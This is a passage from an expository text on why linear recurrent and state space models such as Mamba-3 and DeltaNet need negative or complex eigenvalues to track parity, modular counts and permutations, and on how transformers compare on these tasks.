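A state that only decays can't keep flipping. If the one-number unit with the rule new h = 0.9 × old h + input receives only 1s, its state rises towards 10. It is 9.948 after 50 ones and 9.954 after 51. After about 150, consecutive states are identical in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, but the correct parity still alternates. Letting the decay factor depend on the input doesn't help, because the factor stays constant when every input is the same.

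With a factor of 1, the state equals the count. The output layer would then have to separate odd from even numbers of any size, which is hard to learn. The count would also eventually exceed the available precision.

Grazzi, Siems and colleagues prove this formally in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (2024), extending earlier work by Sarrof and colleagues. A linear recurrent network with finitely many layers and limited precision can solve parity at every length only if its transition matrix has a negative or complex eigenvalue for some input. Multiplying the state by −1 at each 1 and by +1 at each 0 is enough.

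Multiplying by −1 is the same as turning half a circle. Suppose the state is a point on a circle. It starts at angle 0 and turns by π at each 1. For the bits 1, 0, 1, 1, it moves as follows.

| Bit | Turn | Total angle | Cosine | Count so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | π | π | −1 | odd |
| 0 | 0 | π | −1 | odd |
| 1 | π | 2π | 1 | even |
| 1 | π | 3π | −1 | odd |

The angle ends at 3π, whose cosine is −1, so the count is odd. The state never grows, however long the string.

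To count modulo 3, the state rotates a third of a circle for each 1 in the input, so three 1s return it to the start. The cosine of its angle is 1 for remainder 0 and −0.5 for remainders 1 and 2, so the output layer also needs the sine to tell those two apart. Sign flips are not enough for this task. Grazzi and colleagues prove that counting modulo any number that isn't a power of two requires complex eigenvalues, either in a single transition matrix or in a product of several. The networks that learned modular addition relied on similar sine and cosine waves.

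### A wider range for one number

Many linear recurrent models, including Mamba, compute each decay factor as a number s between 0 and 1. Grazzi and colleagues replaced s with 2s − 1, which ranges from −1 to 1 and requires no extra computation. They trained models on sequences of 3 to 40 symbols and tested them on sequences of 40 to 256. In the table, a score of 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and each score is the best of three runs. DeltaNet is a linear recurrent model whose transitions mix the coordinates of the state.

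| Model | Parity | Modular arithmetic without brackets |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba, original range | 0.000 | 0.095 |
| Mamba, wider range | 1.000 | 0.241 |
| DeltaNet, original range | 0.017 | 0.314 |
| DeltaNet, wider range | 1.000 | 0.971 |
| Transformer | 0.022 | 0.031 |

Mamba's failure on parity therefore came from the model rather than from gradient descent. The original model could not represent a solution that works at every length. The wider eigenvalue range made one possible, and training found it. On arithmetic, the wider range helped Mamba much less than DeltaNet. The theory would suggest this, since Mamba's eigenvalues are still real, while products of DeltaNet's transitions can rotate the state.

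### Mamba-3

Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, build rotation into the model directly. The state consists of pairs of numbers, and each pair follows

new pair = decay × (old pair turned by θ) + input,

where the model computes both the decay and the angle θ from the current token. This would be slow to compute as written. Because successive turns in a plane simply add up, the model can leave the state unturned and instead rotate what it writes and reads by the total angle so far. Transformers do something similar with rotary position embeddings, but there the angle depends only on a token's position.

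That difference matters for parity. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, Mamba-3 scored 100. It scored 1.56 when its rotation angles depended only on position, and 2.27 without rotation. Mamba-2 scored 0.90.

### Changing only the damping

Mamba-3 differs from Mamba-2 in several ways, and a state made of pairs might help even if it never oscillates. Liang and Song tested this by rewriting each pair as a damped spring and changing one number, κ. The eigenvalues of the spring are

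−a + √κ and −a − √κ.

If κ is negative, the eigenvalues are complex and the pair oscillates, as in Mamba-3. If κ is zero, the pair is critically damped, with just enough damping to prevent oscillation. If κ lies between 0 and a², the pair is overdamped and returns to rest along two decaying patterns. The size of the state and the rules for writing and reading stayed the same.

The maximum training length rose from 40 to 160, and the test sequences had 224 symbols. The networks had one layer for parity and counting modulo 3, and three layers for arithmetic. Scores again run from 0 (chance) to 100.

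| Model | Parity | Modulo 3 | Arithmetic without brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillating (Mamba-3) | 100.0 | 95.26 | 95.68 |
| Critically damped | 3.22 | 0.32 | 1.97 |
| Overdamped | 3.27 | 0.58 | 81.60 |
| Fixed rotation | 4.05 | 0.85 | 25.49 |
| No rotation | 3.03 | 0.78 | 48.95 |
| Mamba-2 | 3.91 | 0.04 | 36.76 |

On parity and counting modulo 3, every model without input-dependent rotation stayed near chance. The theorems of Grazzi and colleagues predict this for the critically damped and overdamped models, because those models have only positive eigenvalues. A fixed rotation fails because it turns the state at every bit, whether 0 or 1, so the angle depends on the length of the string instead of the number of 1s.

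The arithmetic scores are harder to interpret. The overdamped and critically damped models both lack oscillation, yet their scores are almost 80 points apart. Mamba-3 without rotation scored 48.95 here but 1.49 in Lahoti and colleagues' experiments. Something other than oscillation evidently has a large effect on this task.

Trained networks only approximate the ideal angles. In one pair from the parity network, a 1 turned the state by 179.51° and a 0 turned it by 0.50°. On a string of 1s, the missing 0.49° per bit would add up to 90° after about 184 bits, after which this pair alone would give wrong answers. In a random string, the small turns at the 0s could offset most of the error. A perfect score at 224 bits therefore doesn't guarantee success at every length. The pair from the modulo-3 network was somewhat closer to its ideal, with 119.78° for a 1 and 0.21° for a 0.

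### Why training needs short strings

The correlation rule shows how gradient descent can find the half turn. Suppose each 1 turns a pair by θ, each 0 leaves it alone, and the bits are random. Let the target be +1 for an even count and −1 for an odd one. Early in training, the update depends on the average product of the target and the state. For strings of n bits, this average is at most

sin(θ/2)ⁿ,

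whichever direction the output layer reads from the pair.

| Turn per 1 | 3 bits | 40 bits | 160 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0.35 | 0.000001 | practically 0 |
| 150° | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.004 |
| 170° | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.54 |
| 180° | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At 90°, 3-bit strings give a usable signal but 40-bit strings give almost none. Near 180°, long strings become informative too, and they penalise small errors in the angle more than short strings do. When training mixes lengths, the short strings can therefore bring the angle close to 180° and the long ones can then refine it. Liang and Song kept strings as short as three bits in the training data throughout. The formula describes a single pair with an ideal response to 0s, so it only roughly describes what happens in a full network.

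### Rotation in language models

Ordinary text seldom requires a running count. To see whether rotation helps on such text, Liang and Song trained Mamba-3 with and without it, at 187 million and 444 million parameters. Each model trained on 100 billion tokens in passages of about 2,000 tokens. Liang and Song then measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, on book passages of up to 64,000 tokens. At both sizes, the models with rotation had lower perplexity beyond the training length. At 444 million parameters, the gap grew with passage length.

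Results on LongBench-E, a set of long-document tasks, were mixed. The larger model scored 13.22 with rotation and 10.61 without it, but the smaller one scored 9.53 with rotation and 9.76 without. The larger model's gain came entirely from five of the thirteen tasks, three on learning from examples in the prompt and two on completing code. Its total score on the other eight was slightly lower with rotation.

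Liang and Song also set all the rotation angles to zero in a trained model with 1.5 billion parameters. At 64,000 tokens, perplexity rose from 20.6 to 851. In a separate test on short stretches of layers, removing rotation often hurt the model's ability to predict a word from the preceding passage but had little effect on its recall of facts. The trained model depended on its rotation, but models trained without rotation also kept a stable perplexity far beyond their training length, so rotation isn't necessary for that stability.

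Rotation might help by limiting how much the state builds up. If a state keeps 99% of its value per step and receives a constant input of 1, it grows to 100. If it also turns by 10° per step, it grows only to about 5.8, because contributions from different times partly cancel, as they did in the oscillating spiking neuron. When Liang and Song removed the rotation, the typical size of the state rose from 7.6 to 9.4, which fits this explanation but doesn't show that the smaller state accounts for the better predictions.

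Grazzi and colleagues found that negative eigenvalues improved DeltaNet's perplexity on code and mathematics, but its perplexity on general text during training was slightly worse.

### Counting without rotation

The eigenvalue theorems apply to linear recurrences. A nonlinear network can compute parity without oscillating, for example by keeping its state at one of two points and switching to the other at each 1 in the input.

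van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, trained a network of 100 recurrent ReLU units on every bit string up to length 10. In their tests it was also right on strings as long as 10,000 bits. To see how this happened, they recorded which state the network reached after each string. At first, the states formed a tree, with a separate state for every string. Such a tree fits the training data but doesn't determine what happens on longer strings. Around the time the training loss reached zero, states began to merge. Once only a finite number remained, every further input led from one of them to another, and the error dropped at all lengths at once.

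Merging can happen because the output is a continuous function of the state. Suppose two strings have the same target, and the network is already right about one of them. Moving the state of the other string closer to it also moves that string's output closer to the target. van Rossem and Saxe work this out for two nearby states in an idealised network. The states merge if they require the same output after every continuation in the training data and

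C < N × Gⁿ⁻ᵐ.

N is the number of continuations, n is the length of the shortest continuation, and m is the length of the shorter of the two strings. G is the factor by which the starting weights shrink the distance between states at each step, and C is a constant that depends on the architecture. If G is below 1, merging becomes easier with more data, smaller starting weights and longer strings. In the experiment, 103,460 pairs of states merged, and the two states in each pair had the same future outputs.

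Gradient descent can also produce oscillation in nonlinear networks. In *Grokking in recurrent networks with attractive and oscillatory dynamics*, small recurrent networks learned a yes-or-no version of a modular arithmetic task, inspired by the card game SET. Some networks settled towards resting points, and others oscillated. Those that settled generalised more often when few examples were held back from training, and those that oscillated did so more often when many were. *Phase codes emerge in recurrent neural networks optimized for modular arithmetic* (2023) found an even wider range of solutions. Networks could learn to store the answer in the timing of an oscillation without any built-in bias towards oscillation, but many solved the task in other ways.

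### What transformers can represent but seldom learn

The original Mamba and the transformer both score close to zero on parity in the experiments of Grazzi and colleagues, but for different reasons. In 2022, Chiang and Cholak constructed by hand a transformer that computes parity, but found that gradient descent could not reach such a solution in practice.

*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) explains this using average sensitivity. The sensitivity of a yes-or-no function on a string is the number of bits that would change the answer if flipped one at a time, and average sensitivity is the mean of this number over all strings of a given length. For strings of n bits, parity has an average sensitivity of n, because flipping any bit changes the answer. Deciding whether most of the bits are 1 has an average sensitivity of roughly √n, and reporting the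 first bit has an average sensitivity of 1.

A transformer's attention heads average over positions. If the bits are coded as +1 and −1 and a head weights 100 of them equally, flipping one changes the average by only 0.02. The network has to amplify this small difference to produce the opposite answer. Layer normalisation can do this because it divides by the spread of the activations, and dividing by a very small spread enlarges every difference. But the activations then have to be almost exactly equal, and a slight change in the weights destroys that balance.

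Hahn and Rofin prove a lower bound on this fragility. Take a transformer that always outputs +1 or −1 and is wide compared with its depth. On very long strings, a tiny random change to its weights changes the output by an average squared amount of at least about

average sensitivity / n.

For parity this is 1, so even the smallest change makes many answers wrong. For the first bit and the majority it approaches 0. A transformer that computes parity therefore sits in an extremely narrow minimum of the loss. A transformer that deviates slightly from that minimum may work on short strings but must fail on long enough ones.

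Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on strings of a fixed length between 4 and 30 bits. Many did learn parity, but the longer the strings, the more the networks' outputs changed when the weights were perturbed. For three less sensitive functions, whose answers change less often when one bit is flipped, the outputs changed by orders of magnitude less, and the change hardly grew with length. Hahn and Rofin also trained transformers on some of the inputs to random yes-or-no functions of 10 bits. On the remaining inputs, the networks' answers followed a less sensitive function than the true one. They describe this as a counterpart of spectral bias for sequences, because a highly sensitive function resembles a high-frequency wave.

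If the transformer writes down the running parity after each bit, each step depends only on the previous parity and one new bit. The sensitivity of each step then stays small for strings of any length, and the fragility also stays small, even at a length of about 300.

The theorem describes the limit of very long strings and applies to transformers that read the whole string in both directions, whereas most language models read from left to right. It also describes the shape of the loss, not the path of gradient descent, so it shows how narrow the region of good solutions is but does not prove that training must fail to find it.

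### Attention and recurrence on longer sequences

Transformers and recurrent networks need different amounts of training data, even when the test sequences are no longer than the training ones. In *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026), Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues measured the smallest training set each model needed to learn to add a list of numbers modulo m. They did more than 200,000 training runs, on lists of up to 30 numbers.

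The format of the training data strongly affected how many examples the networks needed. Transformers learned most easily when they wrote out all the partial sums after reading the whole list. For lists of up to 20 numbers modulo 5, this took 1,700 examples, compared with 2 million when they had to give each partial sum right after reading the corresponding number. Recurrent networks did better with the second format, in which each answer matches the current state. They also needed far fewer examples than transformers when the training data gave only the final sum.

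Ebrahimi and colleagues then examined whether training on lists of one length helped with lists of another. It helped recurrent networks, because they apply the same update at every step. Transformers benefited very little and sometimes did worse, which suggests that they learned a separate solution for each length. The more a model shared between lengths, the better it generalised to longer lists. But recurrent networks too failed on longer lists when they had to write out the partial sums after the whole list, probably because their state could not hold all the numbers.

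Attention works better when a task requires looking up details. Lahoti and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on passages of 2,048 tokens. On one test of extracting information from documents, the transformer scored 58.4 and Mamba-3 scored 23.4. At twice the training length, however, the transformer's score on a simple test of finding a hidden item fell from 100 to 0, while Mamba-3 still scored 88.2. They suggest that the transformer's position embeddings may have caused this drop, so attention itself may not be the problem.

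A network that combines the two kinds of layer doesn't automatically gain the strengths of both. *Delayed Attention Training Improves Length Generalization in Transformer–RNN Hybrids* (2025) tested hybrids on a task that required both tracking a state and recalling stored items. When attention was available from the start, the hybrid learned shortcuts that failed on longer sequences. Training the attention layers later prevented this and kept their benefit for recall. The shortcuts resemble the simple clues in the joined images.

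Applying the same layers repeatedly also gives a transformer a form of recurrence. *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026) found that this substantially improved length generalisation in state tracking, while making an ordinary transformer larger did not bring comparable gains. The improvement depended on how the input represented the operations and their positions, and accuracy still approached chance on much longer sequences.

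### Reordering five objects

Rotation in a plane is not enough when the order of events matters. Suppose three cups stand in the order A, B, C. Swapping the first two and then the last two gives B, C, A. Doing the same swaps in the opposite order gives C, A, B. Rotations in a plane can't capture this difference, because turning 30° and then 50° gives the same result as turning 50° and then 30°.

Rochau (2026) states in *Diagonal Equivalence in State Space Models* that one fixed change of coordinates splits all of a layer's transitions into independent one-number recurrences if and only if each transition can be split this way on its own and the order in which they are applied makes no difference. Mamba-3 meets this condition, but DeltaNet generally does not. Mamba-3's transitions therefore can't carry information about order, though what it adds to its state at each step can carry some, and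 further layers can use it.

Fujii and Yamakita (2026), in *Non-Commutative State Tracking with Input-Dependent Low-Rank Updates in Mamba-3*, add a reflection to each transition, which becomes

d × I − β × k × kᵀ.

Here I is the identity matrix, d is the usual decay, and the model computes the direction k and the strength β from the input. With d = 1, β = 2 and k = (1, −1, 0)/√2, this matrix is a reflection that swaps the first two of three numbers and leaves the third alone. The order of two such reflections matters unless their directions are parallel or at right angles. Similarly, the order of two swaps of objects matters only when they share exactly one object.

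They trained models on sequences of up to 64 swaps between neighbouring objects in a set of five. After each swap, the model had to name the current order of all five. The table gives the percentage accuracy after the last swap, averaged over three runs. Chance is about 1.7 per cent, because only 60 of the 120 orders are possible after a given number of swaps.

| Model | 64 swaps | 128 swaps |
|---|---|---|
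| Mamba-3, one block | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Mamba-3, two blocks | 5.53 | 1.11 |
| Mamba-3, four blocks | 52.86 | 2.28 |
| Mamba-3 with reflection, one block | 100.00 | 99.61 |
| DeltaNet with decay and wider range | 100.00 | 100.00 |

More blocks helped at the training length but hardly at all on longer sequences. With the reflection added, a single block solved the task. DeltaNet, which already uses reflections, did just as well once its eigenvalues could be negative, as earlier experiments by Grazzi and colleagues would suggest. The one-block Mamba-3 still scored 99.93% on addition modulo 5, where order makes no difference.

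Fujii and Yamakita also simulated a shell game. The input shows which of five cups hides a ball, then how the cups change places, and the model has to identify the cup with the ball. The training games had up to 16 swaps at irregular intervals. After 128 swaps, the model with rotation and reflection was right 87.83% of the time, and the extended DeltaNet 23.70%, close to the 20% expected by chance.

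Without rotation, the model with reflections did even better, at 95.74%. Removing rotation also improved accuracy on long sequences in the task of naming the order. In both tasks, the correct answer depends on which swaps occurred and in what order, but not on when. Fujii and Yamakita suggest that rotation may make longer sequences harder by adding a dependence on timing.
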